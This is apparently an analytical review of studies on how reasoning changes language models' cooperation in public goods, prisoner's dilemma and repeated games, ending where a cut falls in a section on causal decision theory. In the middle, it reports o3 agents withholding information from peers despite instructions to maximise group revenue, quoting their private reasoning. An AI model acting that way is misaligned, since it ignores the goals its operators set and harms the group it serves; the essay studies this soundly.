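They also compared reasoning and non-reasoning models from four developers. Besides the public goods game, the models played a prisoner's dilemma and a dictator game, in which one player decides how many of 100 points to give a partner who has no say.

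| | Dictator game, share given | Prisoner's dilemma, cooperation | Public goods game, cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50% | 95% | 96% |
| o1 (reasoning) | 42% | 16% | 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 47% | 96% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (reasoning) | 30% | 3% | 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 49% | 3% | 23% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 28% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41% | 100% | 99% |
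| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking on | 32% | 96% | 93% |

Cooperation fell in every pair, but by very different amounts. The researchers switched thinking on within a single model only for Claude, which still cooperated in more than 90 percent of trials. DeepSeek-V3 hardly ever cooperated in the dilemma even without reasoning. These differences fit the finding in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* that a model's developer explains more of the variation in cooperation than its reasoning capability does.

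The same paper cites meta-analyses in which people cooperated in about 37 percent of one-shot prisoner's dilemmas and contributed about 38 percent of their endowment in public goods games. GPT-4o, when answering directly, was therefore far more cooperative than people, while o1 was less cooperative than people.

Some of the cooperation without reasoning may reflect a preference for the first option rather than generosity. In the published prompts, Option A is always the cooperative choice, and in two further games it is the choice to punish. Gemini 2.0 Flash may have simply favored the first option, since it chose Option A in at least 96 percent of trials in all four games. Swapping the labels would have settled whether it did. Such a preference can't explain GPT-4o's results, because GPT-4o chose Option A only 13 percent of the time in one of the punishment games.

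Li and Shirado then had GPT-4o and o1 play ten rounds in groups of four, without telling the models that the game would repeat. All-GPT-4o groups earned 3,932 points on average, and all-o1 groups earned 740. (These figures appear to be the whole group's gain over keeping all its points, with a maximum of 4,000.) In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by free-riding on it, but groups with more o1 players earned less overall. Groups with two of each started at about 58 percent cooperation and ended below 50 percent. GPT-4o cooperated less as the rounds went on, and o1 cooperated somewhat more.

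### Free-riding when players can punish

People often sustain cooperation by punishing free riders. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models do the same. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds. In each round, every agent joined a group with or without sanctions, then chose how many of its 20 tokens to contribute to that group's pot. The pot grew by a factor of 1.6 before the members split it evenly. In the group with sanctions, an agent could then spend a token to give another member 1 token or take 3 away.

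Agents also received 20 tokens to spend on sanctions. If they spent none of these, each agent would earn 52 tokens a round when everyone contributed fully and 40 when nobody contributed. In the table, free-riding means contributing 5 tokens or fewer.

| | Average contribution | Free-riding | Payoff per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 0% | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 0% | 41.4 |
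| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 48.1 |
| o3-mini, high effort (one run) | 12.6 | 30% | 37.0 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 0% | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 7% | 43.7 |
| o1-preview (one run) | 9.2 | 51% | 43.5 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% | 39.8 |

Every reasoning model contributed less than every non-reasoning model. People in the original experiment by Gürerk and colleagues contributed 18.3 tokens on average, close to Llama's figure. They also punished more often than they rewarded, while all the models did the opposite.

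The study compares different amounts of reasoning within a single model only for o3-mini, whose average contribution rose across its three effort settings, from 9.3 to 11.1 to 12.6 tokens. Contributions were also more extreme at high effort, where 66 percent were 15 tokens or more and 30 percent were 5 or fewer. The high-effort setting was run only once, so this is weak evidence that effort increases cooperation, but it does count against the view that more reasoning always reduces it.

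### Do people also become less generous when they think?

Li and Shirado borrowed their title from *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed*, a 2012 paper by Rand, Greene and Nowak on human cooperation. Rand and his colleagues found that people who decided faster in a public goods game were more likely to cooperate, and concluded that cooperation is intuitive and that reflection can make people more selfish.

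This finding did not hold up well in a large replication. Bouwmeester and colleagues (2017) reported results from 21 laboratories that randomly assigned people to decide quickly or to wait. Average contributions in the two groups differed by less than half a percentage point. A gap of about 10 percentage points appeared only when the analysis excluded people who had broken the time limit. Excluding them undermines the random assignment, because people who need longer to decide may also be less generous.

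Li and Shirado acknowledge that researchers still debate the human result. Their findings about GPT-4o don't depend on it, but a disputed result is weak evidence that models become less cooperative through a process they share with people. Li and Shirado instead suggest that training on human feedback makes a model's immediate answers cooperative, and they speculate that reasoning techniques carry over a zero-sum approach from programs built to win at poker. They tested neither idea. The second seems less plausible to me than the first, since developers train reasoning models largely on mathematics and programming.

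### Finding the best action or changing the goal

Neither study gave the models a goal. Li and Shirado told them that "preferable strategies" were uncertain, and Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues deliberately left the goal out. The fall in cooperation therefore has two possible explanations. The models may have aimed for their own points all along, and reasoning may have helped them work out that free-riding earns more. Or reasoning may have led them to interpret an unclear task as maximizing their own points.

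The best evidence for the first explanation comes from a study that did state a goal. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) told seven models to aim for long-term cumulative reward and ran each with and without written reasoning. In one condition, the agents saw no record of earlier rounds, so they couldn't reward or punish past behavior, and free-riding was the best choice. The table shows how often the models cooperated in a three-player public goods game in this condition. The figures for models without written reasoning were calculated from the published average payoffs.

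| | Direct answer | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 3% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 100% | 4% |
| Mistral 7B | 94% | 66% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 34% | 11% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 16% | 4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0% | 8% |

Reasoning moved five of the seven models toward the action that best served the stated goal. The two GPT-OSS models may have reasoned in both conditions, since they are reasoning models and the direct condition limited their output to a decision but didn't prevent them from reasoning first. In the prisoner's dilemma without a history, all seven models cooperated less with reasoning. Llama 3.3's cooperation rate fell from 100 to 36 percent.

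A reply from Llama 3.3 in Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' experiment also suggests that some models cooperate because they miscalculate. The reply's reasons for contributing all 20 tokens included the claim that this would maximize the project's earnings "and, by extension, my own payoff." With all seven agents in one group, a contributed token returns only 0.23 tokens to its giver, so that claim is wrong unless other agents respond with rewards or larger contributions. The reasoning models that de Melo and colleagues tested almost always cooperated in the harmony game, where cooperating is the dominant action, so reasoning apparently doesn't make models avoid cooperation regardless of the incentives.

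In the dictator game, reasoning models gave less than their counterparts in all four pairs. Better calculation can't explain this, because the prompt already states that players keep whatever they don't give away. The result suggests instead that the reasoning models' goal had shifted. It had not shifted all the way to the textbook goal of maximizing one's own payoff, because even DeepSeek-R1, which never cooperated in the other two games, gave away 28 percent of its points.

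Li and Shirado describe a five-step reasoning chain from GPT-4o that shows how such a shift might happen. The model first clarified the objective, then analyzed cooperation and defection and compared the outcomes. In the last step, it set out to "ensure self-interest," although the prompt did not include that instruction.

A model can also identify the dominant action without choosing it. In a transcript from *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (2026), a model playing a public goods game with one partner wrote that a purely self-interested player would contribute nothing. It then argued for a small contribution to signal willingness to cooperate.

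The goal stated in the prompt seems to matter a great deal for newer models. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) told models to maximize their own points, and recent models defected in one-shot dilemmas with or without reasoning. GPT-4o free-rode about 80 percent of the time in their public goods game, compared with 4 percent when it answered Li and Shirado's prompt directly. The goal may not account for all of that difference, because Tewolde and colleagues also asked GPT-4o to reason step by step. But the recent models defected even without reasoning, which shows that they no longer need written steps to find the dominant action.

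Both explanations are probably right for some models. An experiment could separate them by running one model at several effort levels under three prompts: one tells it to maximize its own tokens, one tells it to maximize the group's tokens, and one states no goal. If effort only improves calculation, then as effort increases, contributions should fall under the first prompt and rise or stay high under the second. If contributions fall only under the prompt that states no goal, effort is changing the goal the model adopts.

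### Less cooperation without more gain

A model that cooperates less isn't necessarily closer to the textbook optimizer. In Li and Shirado's third-party punishment game, one player takes points from another, and the model can give up 6 points to remove 30 from the taker. A textbook optimizer would keep its 6 points, because the game ends there. DeepSeek-R1 punished in all 100 trials and DeepSeek-V3 in 95. In the ultimatum game, where a player who rejects an offer gets nothing, the lowest offer R1 would accept averaged 22 points, compared with 10 for V3. R1 played exactly like a textbook optimizer in the dilemma but gave up points in these two games.

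Punishment was also expensive in Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' experiment. At high reasoning effort, o3-mini's contributions would have earned each agent about 47.5 tokens a round if nobody had punished anyone. Each agent actually earned 37.0, less than if they had all contributed nothing and punished nobody. Punishment cost the agents far more than it gained them, though it can be worthwhile in a repeated game if it makes others contribute.

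In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) remove the conflict between individual and group interests. Ten copies of a model work for 20 rounds on tasks that each require four pieces of information, most of which other agents hold. Requesting and sending information are free, and a sender keeps its own copy. The researchers prompt every agent to maximize the whole system's revenue and to cooperate. A simple program that requests everything it needs, answers every request and submits finished tasks completes 204 tasks.

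To find out why models fell short of this, the researchers automated one side of the exchange at a time. The model still had to submit tasks, but it only had to answer requests when requesting was automated, and only had to ask for what it needed when answering was automated. The table shows tasks completed as a percentage of the program's total.

| | Nothing automated | Automatic requests | Automatic answers |
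|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46% | 71% | 76% |
| GPT-5-mini | 39% | 19% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31% | 86% | 26% |
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6% | 30% | 14% |

o3 could do the work almost perfectly when other agents' help was guaranteed, so its low score came mainly from not helping. The researchers searched the models' private reasoning for talk of withholding information, using it as leverage or putting their own tasks first. They found such language in 39.3 percent of o3's entries and in none of those from Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4. In one entry, o3 planned to "await replies before sending any information so I can retain what I need." It would have retained the information anyway.

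Withholding information doesn't optimize either of the obvious goals. It lowers the group's revenue, which o3 was instructed to maximize, and doesn't directly raise the agent's own. If the agents were using information as leverage to get more help in return, the strategy failed on selfish terms too, since the ten o3 agents completed only 34 tasks between them, compared with 161 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

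The evidence that models withheld help deliberately is much weaker for o3-mini. Only 0.1 percent of its entries contained defection-minded language. Automatic requests also cut its output from 50 to 17 percent, although they should make it easier for a willing model to help. Perhaps o3-mini struggled to process so many requests at once.

A small payment for each piece of information sent, worth a tenth of a task, raised o3's output from 34 tasks to 100. Spelling out the best policy in the prompt raised it only to 63. This suggests that o3 gave some weight to its own revenue despite its instructions. GPT-5-mini's output was higher with the explicit policy (157 tasks) than with the payment (137).

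The study shows that a capable reasoning model can be uncooperative without gaining anything from it. It doesn't show that reasoning causes withholding, because it compares different models at one setting each, and the best performer, Gemini 2.5 Pro, is also a reasoning model.

More reasoning can also hurt groups that have no conflict of interest. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) tested pairs of agents that had to coordinate without agreeing on a convention beforehand. Higher reasoning effort lowered the scores of Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5 Mini because they more often made up a convention and relied on their partner to follow it. On another measure, higher effort helped three other models, Claude Opus 5 most of all.

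### Large groups and scarce resources

Individual free-riding does more damage in large groups. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, had three small current models write strategies for repeated games and turn them into code. The code then played the games, which made groups of up to 256 practical. The prompt asked for either a selfish or a collective strategy. In a public goods game, Claude Haiku 4.5's selfish strategies cooperated 8 percent of the time and its collective ones 68 percent. For GPT-5.4 Mini, the figures were 9 and 67 percent. A few words about the goal therefore changed these models' behavior about as much as fifteen reasoning steps changed GPT-4o's.

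The researchers also simulated 512 users who choose a model and an attitude and tend to copy other users who earn more. The table shows the results after 2,000 rounds of copying. Welfare is 0 percent at the worst possible total payoff and 100 percent at the best.

| | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 | Collective users, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
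| Public goods | 65% | 4% | 40% | 11% |
| Shared risk | 57% | 23% | 18% | 9% |
| Shared resource | 91% | 15% | 56% | 19% |

The payoffs in the public goods game explain part of this difference. The game doubles contributions and splits them evenly among the group, so a contributor gets back half of what it gives in a group of 4 but only about 3 percent in a group of 64. Small groups are also more likely to consist entirely of cooperators by chance. These all-cooperator groups earn a lot, and other users copy them.

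These results suggest that competition between users can push a population toward selfish agents even if many users start with cooperative ones. All the models ran at low reasoning effort, so the results don't show what more reasoning would do.

Scarcity matters as well as group size. Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, had seven agents repeatedly decide whether to use a resource, such as a set of charging stations, that could serve only one to six of them at a time. If too many tried, the resource overloaded. Johnson made the population more sophisticated by mixing different language models, letting agents adjust their behavior by trial and error, and letting them form groups. The simplest population overloaded the resource least when it could serve fewer than about half of the agents, but the most sophisticated populations almost never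 overloaded it when it could serve more.

When there was room for only one agent, the most sophisticated population overloaded the system 91.5 percent of the time. The simplest agents decide by flipping a weighted coin, and seven of them would overload it 26 percent of the time. But this is a demanding baseline, because the coin's weight is the resource's capacity divided by the number of agents, so average demand equals capacity. A cheap device without information about the capacity couldn't set its coin this way.

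The models were GPT-2 and others like it, with 124 to 410 million parameters, and they only predicted the next number in a list of past demand, so "intelligence" in the title also doesn't mean reasoning. Johnson cites a study by Mori and colleagues in which GPT-4-turbo, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did worse than small models in the same game. That makes the result less likely to be a quirk of tiny models, but the study compares model sizes, not amounts of reasoning.

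## Reciprocity, last rounds and convergence in repeated games

When two players meet repeatedly, each can use later rounds to reward the other's cooperation and punish defection. Even a player who cares only about its own points can therefore gain by cooperating, so cooperation in a repeated game isn't necessarily a departure from the textbook optimizer. This incentive disappears in the last round because no rounds follow it. Current models behave in opposite ways in the last round, and the differences don't correspond to how much they reason.

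### A known last round

Suppose two players know that they will play the prisoner's dilemma exactly ten times. As before, each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. In round 10, no choice can affect a later round, so defecting is dominant, just as in a single game. In round 9, both players can foresee that they will defect in round 10 whatever happens now, so cooperating brings no later reward and defecting is better again. The same argument, called backward induction, applies to round 8 and so on back to round 1. Two players who follow it earn 10 points each, while two who cooperate throughout earn 30 each.

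Defecting in round 10 requires no belief about the opponent, but the earlier a player starts defecting, the more steps of reasoning it needs. Suppose a level-0 player uses tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. The best response is to play tit-for-tat for nine rounds and defect in the tenth, which earns 32 points. The best response to that strategy is to start defecting in round 9. Each further level starts one round earlier, so defecting from the beginning takes ten steps of reasoning, and a model that cooperates for nine rounds and then defects has shown only one of them.

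### An uncertain end

If nobody knows which round will be the last, backward induction has nowhere to start. Suppose the game continues after each round with probability δ. The opponent uses a strategy called grim trigger, which cooperates until the other player defects and then defects forever. A player who always cooperates with this opponent expects to earn

3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3 / (1 − δ).

A player who defects from the start earns 5 once and 1 in every later round:

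5 + δ + δ² + … = 5 + δ / (1 − δ).

Cooperating is at least as good when 3 ≥ 5(1 − δ) + δ, which simplifies to

δ ≥ (5 − 3) / (5 − 1) = 0.5.

| Probability of another round | Expected points from cooperating | Expected points from defecting |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 4 | 5.3 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.75 | 12 | 8 |
| 0.99 | 300 | 104 |

Permanent defection is the harshest punishment available in this game, so no strategy can sustain constant cooperation when δ is below 0.5. Milder punishments need a higher δ. Against tit-for-tat, for example, a player who alternates between defecting and cooperating earns 5 and 0 in turn, which beats steady cooperation unless δ is at least two-thirds.

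Always defecting is also an equilibrium, whatever the probability, because a player whose opponent will defect forever can do no better than defect too. Above the threshold, textbook optimizers could therefore always cooperate or always defect, and knowing that agents will reach an equilibrium doesn't tell us which one.

### Cooperating for the sake of a reputation

Even with a known last round, a payoff maximizer may have good reason to cooperate early. Backward induction assumes that each player is certain the other is a textbook optimizer who is certain of the same thing. Kreps, Milgrom, Roberts and Wilson showed in 1982 that a little doubt about this can sustain cooperation for most of a long game.

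Suppose your opponent plays tit-for-tat with probability p and otherwise always defects. In a ten-round game, you could always defect, or play tit-for-tat for nine rounds and defect in the tenth. Against a tit-for-tat player, the second plan earns 32 points and constant defection earns 14. Against a defector, the second plan earns 9 and constant defection earns 10. The second plan is therefore better on average if 18p > 1 − p, which means p above 1/19, or about 5 percent. In a 20-round game, the threshold falls to about 2.6 percent.

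An optimizer also has a reason to imitate a tit-for-tat player until near the end, because an opponent who mistakes it for one will keep cooperating. Kreps and his colleagues proved that the number of rounds with any defection stays below a limit that doesn't grow with the length of the game.

This argument explains early cooperation but not cooperation in the final round, when a reputation is no longer useful. A player who cooperates in the final round either values something besides its own points or hasn't noticed that the game is ending.

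### Similar depth, different cooperation

In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso compared 25 models on 38 games and scored their strategic depth on two guessing games, a money-request game and two centipede games. In a centipede game, players take turns choosing whether to pass or to end the game for a slightly larger share, and a player using backward induction ends it at the first turn. The depth scores ranged from 0.54 to 0.90. Cooperation ranged from 1.5 percent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.6.

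The study describes the difference in cooperation as 48-fold, which exaggerates the contrast because the lowest rate is close to zero. The coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) gives a fairer comparison. It is 0.11 for depth and about 0.5 for cooperation (calculated from the published rates), so cooperation still varies roughly five times as much.

The cooperation rates combine ten games, including four versions of the prisoner's dilemma and three public goods games. Most games lasted ten rounds, and the models were told the number of rounds in the prompt. The budget models played one another as well as scripted opponents. The nine frontier models played only scripted opponents, with one trial for each combination of game and script, so their rates for individual games are very uncertain.

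Affonso also tested two models with thinking on and off, along with DeepSeek's V3 and R1. According to the study, thinking raised depth scores in all three pairs. Its effect on cooperation was much smaller:

| | Overall cooperation | After the opponent cooperated | After the opponent defected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 39.8% | 68.5% | 5.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, thinking | 39.3% | 67.9% | 3.7% |
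| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 28.5% | 54.0% | 11.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking | 26.5% | 50.1% | 6.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 31.0% | 54.8% | 8.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 36.6% | 50.7% | 22.8% |

In Li and Shirado's one-shot games, R1 cooperated less than V3. In the repeated games here, it cooperated more than V3, entirely because it forgave defections more often, even though it was slightly less likely to return cooperation. Thinking made Claude Haiku and Gemini a little less forgiving.

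Thinking could change how a model plays even if the average stays the same. A model that discovers backward induction should defect more, while one that recognizes the value of a reputation should cooperate more in early rounds, and these effects could cancel out. Comparing the pairs round by round would show whether they did.

### What models do in the last round

The table shows how often some of Affonso's models cooperated at the beginning and end of ten-round games.

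| | Round 1 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 55.6% | 56.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 58.9% | 58.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 60.9% | 32.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.9% | 54.1% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.5% | 30.4% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.7% | 47.1% | 1.5% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.4% | 1.3% | 0.5% |

Gemini 3 Pro behaved much as the reputation argument predicts. Claude Opus 4.6 treated round 10 like any other round. Over the whole game, it cooperated 93 percent of the time after an opponent cooperated and 4.5 percent after a defection, so its 57 percent cooperation rate in round 10 probably reflects how many of the scripted opponents were still cooperating by then, rather than indecision.

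One trial per combination is enough for this contrast because it pools many games, 72 played by Opus and 61 by Gemini 3 Pro. If the games are independent, the margin of error for Opus is about 11 percentage points, and Gemini's true rate is unlikely to exceed 6 percent.

Last-round defection is not evidence that Gemini reasons better than Claude, because it takes very little reasoning. GPT-4.1, which OpenAI did not train as a reasoning model, almost always defected in the last round. Affonso suggests that the Claude models value cooperation for its own sake, since their written reasons mention fairness and mutual benefit even in round 10. But he acknowledges that they may just be disinclined to apply backward induction when deciding whether to cooperate. GPT-5 Nano's near-constant defection is also hard to attribute to a lack of reasoning. The study lists it as a non-thinking model, but GPT-5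 models reason by default.

De Melo and colleagues provide a stronger test, because their newer models all ran at high reasoning settings. Each model played 20 rounds against a script presented as a person. Both players got 5 if they cooperated and 3 if they defected. If only one defected, the defector got 7 and the cooperator got 2. One script, called generosity, always cooperated after the model cooperated and sometimes cooperated after it defected. The other, called extortion, often defected after the model cooperated, but cooperated just enough to give the model a reason to continue. The researchers also varied the counterpart's stated reputation and showed the models a face that expressed an emotion after each round.

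The table shows how often each model cooperated with the generous script in round 20, with all reputations and emotions combined. The human figures come from an earlier experiment with the same design.

| | Cooperated in the last round |
|---|---|
| People | 171 of 329 (52%) |
| Claude 3.5 | 351 of 351 (100%) |
| GPT-4o | 252 of 351 (72%) |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 257 of 351 (73%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 90 of 90 (100%) |
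| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 90 (0%) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 55 of 90 (61%) |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 always cooperated and GPT-5.2 never did, although Claude ran at Anthropic's "high" and "max" settings and GPT-5.2 at OpenAI's "xhigh". A lack of thinking time therefore explains Claude's behavior poorly. Beliefs about the counterpart don't explain the difference either. When the counterpart had a good reputation and a cooperative expression, GPT-5.2 expected it to cooperate and defected anyway. This is textbook play, because defecting in the last round earns a higher payoff whatever the counterpart does. Gemini was more likely to cooperate when the counterpart had a good reputation, although reputation shouldn't matter to a payoff maximizer in that round.

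Over the 20 rounds, the two generations of Claude cooperated almost equally often, at 56.8 and 56.7 percent. All three newer models responded strongly to what the counterpart did, but only Gemini's response was much stronger than its predecessor's. On average, the newer models cooperated 91 percent of the time with the generous script and 18 percent with the extortionate one.

The second figure doesn't necessarily reflect good optimization. When an extortioner never changes its strategy, its partner's best long-run reply is to cooperate, even though the extortioner gains more from it. The models' explanations instead describe tit-for-tat as a way to make the counterpart change its behavior. This would be reasonable with a person, who might change, but the counterpart was a script with a fixed strategy.

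### A check on whether models understand the payoffs

A model might cooperate in the dilemma because it favors cooperation or because it misreads the payoffs. De Melo and colleagues used their harmony game to help distinguish these explanations. In that game, each player gets 8 points if both cooperate, 3 if both defect and 7 if they choose differently, so cooperating earns a player more whatever the other does.

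The older models failed to cooperate consistently in this game partly because they made mistakes about the payoffs. Claude 3.5 defected in one round because it thought defecting guaranteed at least 7 points, when it would earn only 3 if the counterpart also defected. GPT-5.2 correctly listed all four payoffs and concluded that cooperating was dominant.

At minimum thinking effort, the newer models played the harmony game once in each of the 18 conditions. The researchers report only one defection, by Claude in the fifth round against an extortionate script. GPT-5.2 still cooperated throughout, but its explanations were sometimes less accurate. For instance, it called cooperation only weakly dominant, which would mean that cooperating sometimes does no better than defecting.

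Claude's one defection may have been an attempt to change the counterpart's behavior rather than a mistake about the game. The counterpart had defected four times in a row, and Claude wrote that defecting might persuade it to switch. Claude would lose 4 points by trying this. If it worked, mutual cooperation would earn Claude 1 extra point in each of the remaining 15 rounds, so Claude would come out ahead if the change lasted at least five rounds. An action that is dominated in a single round can be sensible in a repeated game if it changes what the opponent does later.

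The researchers did these low-effort runs only for the harmony game, so the runs don't show how effort affects play in the dilemma itself. A reasoning mode also doesn't guarantee that a model will pass. Six open-weight models played too, including thinking versions of Kimi-VL and Qwen 3.5, and none of them always cooperated.

### When learning agents approach equilibrium

The evidence so far concerns games of 10 or 20 rounds. Kang (2026) studies games that go on forever in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, and proves that agents who learn about each other and respond sensibly will eventually play almost as they would in some Nash equilibrium of the remaining game.

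The theorem applies to agents that meet two conditions. First, each agent starts with beliefs about its opponent's strategy and updates them by Bayes' rule, which raises the probability of strategies that predicted the observed moves well. Second, each agent must eventually choose plans that are close to the best response to its beliefs, though it doesn't need a good plan for situations that never arise.

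Kang adds further assumptions to make these conditions achievable:

- No agent may rule out in advance something that can actually happen. In the version for language models, each agent considers a finite list of possible strategies, and the opponent's true strategy must be on it.
- Play must eventually reveal either the opponent's true strategy or one that makes no difference to the agent's best plan.
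- The game must not belong to a class in which learning and optimizing can conflict. This excludes rock-paper-scissors and also the lopsided pennies game.

The proof first uses a classic result about Bayesian learning, that an agent that hasn't ruled out the truth will come to forecast future play accurately along the path that play actually takes. It then accounts for language models choosing somewhat randomly. Kang models such an agent as drawing a single guess about its opponent from its current beliefs and playing the best response to that guess. With payoffs on a scale from 0 to 1, the resulting loss is at most the probability that two independent draws would differ. An agent that assigns 90 percent probability to one strategy and 10 percent to another loses at most 0.18 per round on average. At 99 percent, the limit falls to about 0.02. Finally, the proof combines accurate forecasts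 with nearly best responses to show that play gets close to an equilibrium.

Kang also proves a weaker result for agents that only predict the opponent's next move and respond to it. These agents end up in an equilibrium of the single-round game. In the prisoner's dilemma this means mutual defection, because an agent that looks only one round ahead sees no downside to defecting. Agents that plan over future rounds can sustain cooperation. The effect of reasoning on cooperation can therefore depend on how far ahead the agent plans.

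Whether the theorem describes real language models depends mostly on whether its assumptions hold. Models that keep a fixed level of play without updating, as Teo argues Qwen 2.5 does, fail the first condition. Huynh and colleagues' models often identified the plan with the higher payoff and then didn't follow it, which casts doubt on the second. The agents' lists of possible opponents may also omit one that reasons in an unfamiliar way. The theorem sets no limit on how long convergence takes, and both constant defection and constant cooperation satisfy it.

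Kang's experiments used copies of one model, Qwen 3.5-27B, in five games, including the prisoner's dilemma, a coordination game and a game about store promotions. Each run lasted at least 200 rounds and then continued with probability 0.75 after every round. The model either answered with its reasoning suppressed, predicted the opponent's next move before acting, or used Kang's full procedure. The weights and the information about the game stayed the same across these three conditions, which makes this one of the better designs for isolating the effect of a reasoning method.

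Kang reports that the simulations confirmed the theory's predictions, including that one-step prediction generally fails to sustain cooperation and the full procedure succeeds. But in the full procedure, the model only picks the opponent's likely strategy from a list. A separate step simulates several replies and selects the one with the highest value. Kang also chose the listed strategies so that an observed move would eventually rule out the wrong ones. The experiments therefore show that the method works when a designer supplies the planning and a suitable list. They are weaker evidence about what the same model would do by thinking longer unaided.

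### Long memories and written reasoning

Punishing and rewarding an opponent requires remembering what it did. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu and colleagues tested whether a longer record of past rounds helps. Copies of each of seven models played a prisoner's dilemma, a public goods game, a traveler's dilemma and a trust game, in which one player risks points hoping the other will return some. The games lasted up to 500 rounds, and the agents knew that each round had a 99 percent chance of being followed by another. The prompt showed them between 0 and 80 past rounds.

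When the models reasoned in writing, they usually cooperated much more after seeing one or two past rounds than after seeing none. Showing them more rounds then lowered cooperation in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game. The size of the decline varied widely. GPT-OSS-20B's cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma fell from 92 percent with two visible rounds to 21 percent with 80, while Mistral 7B's in the trust game fell only from 38 to 35 percent. In the prisoner's dilemma, five of the seven models almost always cooperated whenever they saw at least one past round.

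One plausible explanation is that an accidental defection stays visible for longer. If two players each defect by mistake in 1 percent of rounds, a record of two rounds contains no mistakes 96 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for a record of 80 rounds. If the players also retaliate whenever they can see a defection, each retaliation adds another defection for them to see.

Liu and colleagues tested whether the content of the record mattered or only its length. In the trust game, they kept 80 rounds in the prompt but replaced the oldest 78 with invented rounds of mutual cooperation. Cooperation recovered substantially in all five models they tested, which rules out prompt length as the main cause of the decline. A sensible player should also trust an opponent more after seeing 78 rounds of cooperation, so the result doesn't show that the models were reasoning badly.

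In other runs, an agent that could see two rounds of history played against one that could see 80. The agent with the longer record cooperated less, by 28 percentage points for Llama 4 Scout in the trust game. Both agents had played the same game, so the difference came from how much of its history each could see.

Written reasoning had its most striking effect on Llama 3.3 70B in the trust game with 80 visible rounds, where the model cooperated 100 percent of the time without reasoning and 6.9 percent with it. But the researchers chose this example by taking the game in which each model did worst. Their full results for 80 rounds are more mixed. Reasoning lowered the average discounted reward by more than 5 percent in 11 of the 28 combinations, raised it by more than 5 percent in 4, and made a smaller difference in the other 13.

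With 80 visible rounds, reasoning cut Gemma 3 12B's reward in the traveler's dilemma from 5.0 to 2.8 but raised it in the trust game from 4.1 to 6.3. Longer records also hurt some models that didn't write out their reasoning. Llama 4 Scout's reward in the trust game fell from 8.4 with two visible rounds to 5.4 with 80. Written reasoning often makes this decline worse.

Agents that cooperate less in these games can still be in equilibrium, because defecting is the best response once both sides expect defection. Reasoning may therefore help some agents settle into an equilibrium that leaves both poorer. The probability of another round was always 0.99, so the experiment can't show whether the models would respond to the threshold, for example by cooperating at 0.75 and defecting at 0.25.

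How a model reasons seems to matter, as well as whether it does. Liu and colleagues found that combinations in which cooperation survived had more language about the long term in their written reasoning. They then trained Mistral 7B on examples of such reasoning from the public goods game. With 80 visible rounds, its cooperation in that game rose from 50 to nearly 100 percent. In games it hadn't trained on, cooperation rose from 85 to 100 percent in the prisoner's dilemma, from 17 to 96 percent in the traveler's dilemma and from 35 to 100 percent in the trust game.

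The training may have taught the model to cooperate more than to look ahead. The researchers selected the training examples for their reasoning, not their final choice, but 98 percent of them ended in cooperation. A game with an announced last round would help separate the two explanations, because a payoff maximizer that had learned foresight should defect at the end, while a model that had only learned to cooperate would keep cooperating.

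## Cooperation between agents that reason alike

To test for a Nash equilibrium, you ask what one player could gain by switching strategies while the others keep theirs. This makes sense for people who decide separately, but less so for two copies of a language model with the same weights and prompt, because whatever leads one copy to switch will probably lead the other to switch too.

Suppose two copies of a model play the usual prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. If each independently cooperates with probability p, each earns 1 + 3p − p² on average. This average rises from 1 when they always defect to 3 when they always cooperate, so a developer who could set p for both copies would choose p = 1. But each copy chooses only its own action, and defecting still earns it more whatever the other copy does.

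### Causal and evidential reasoning

Philosophers disagree about what a player in this position should do. Under causal decision theory, the player should choose the action that will cause the best result. One copy's choice can't affect what the other does, so the usual dominance argument applies and the player should defect, even against an exact copy.

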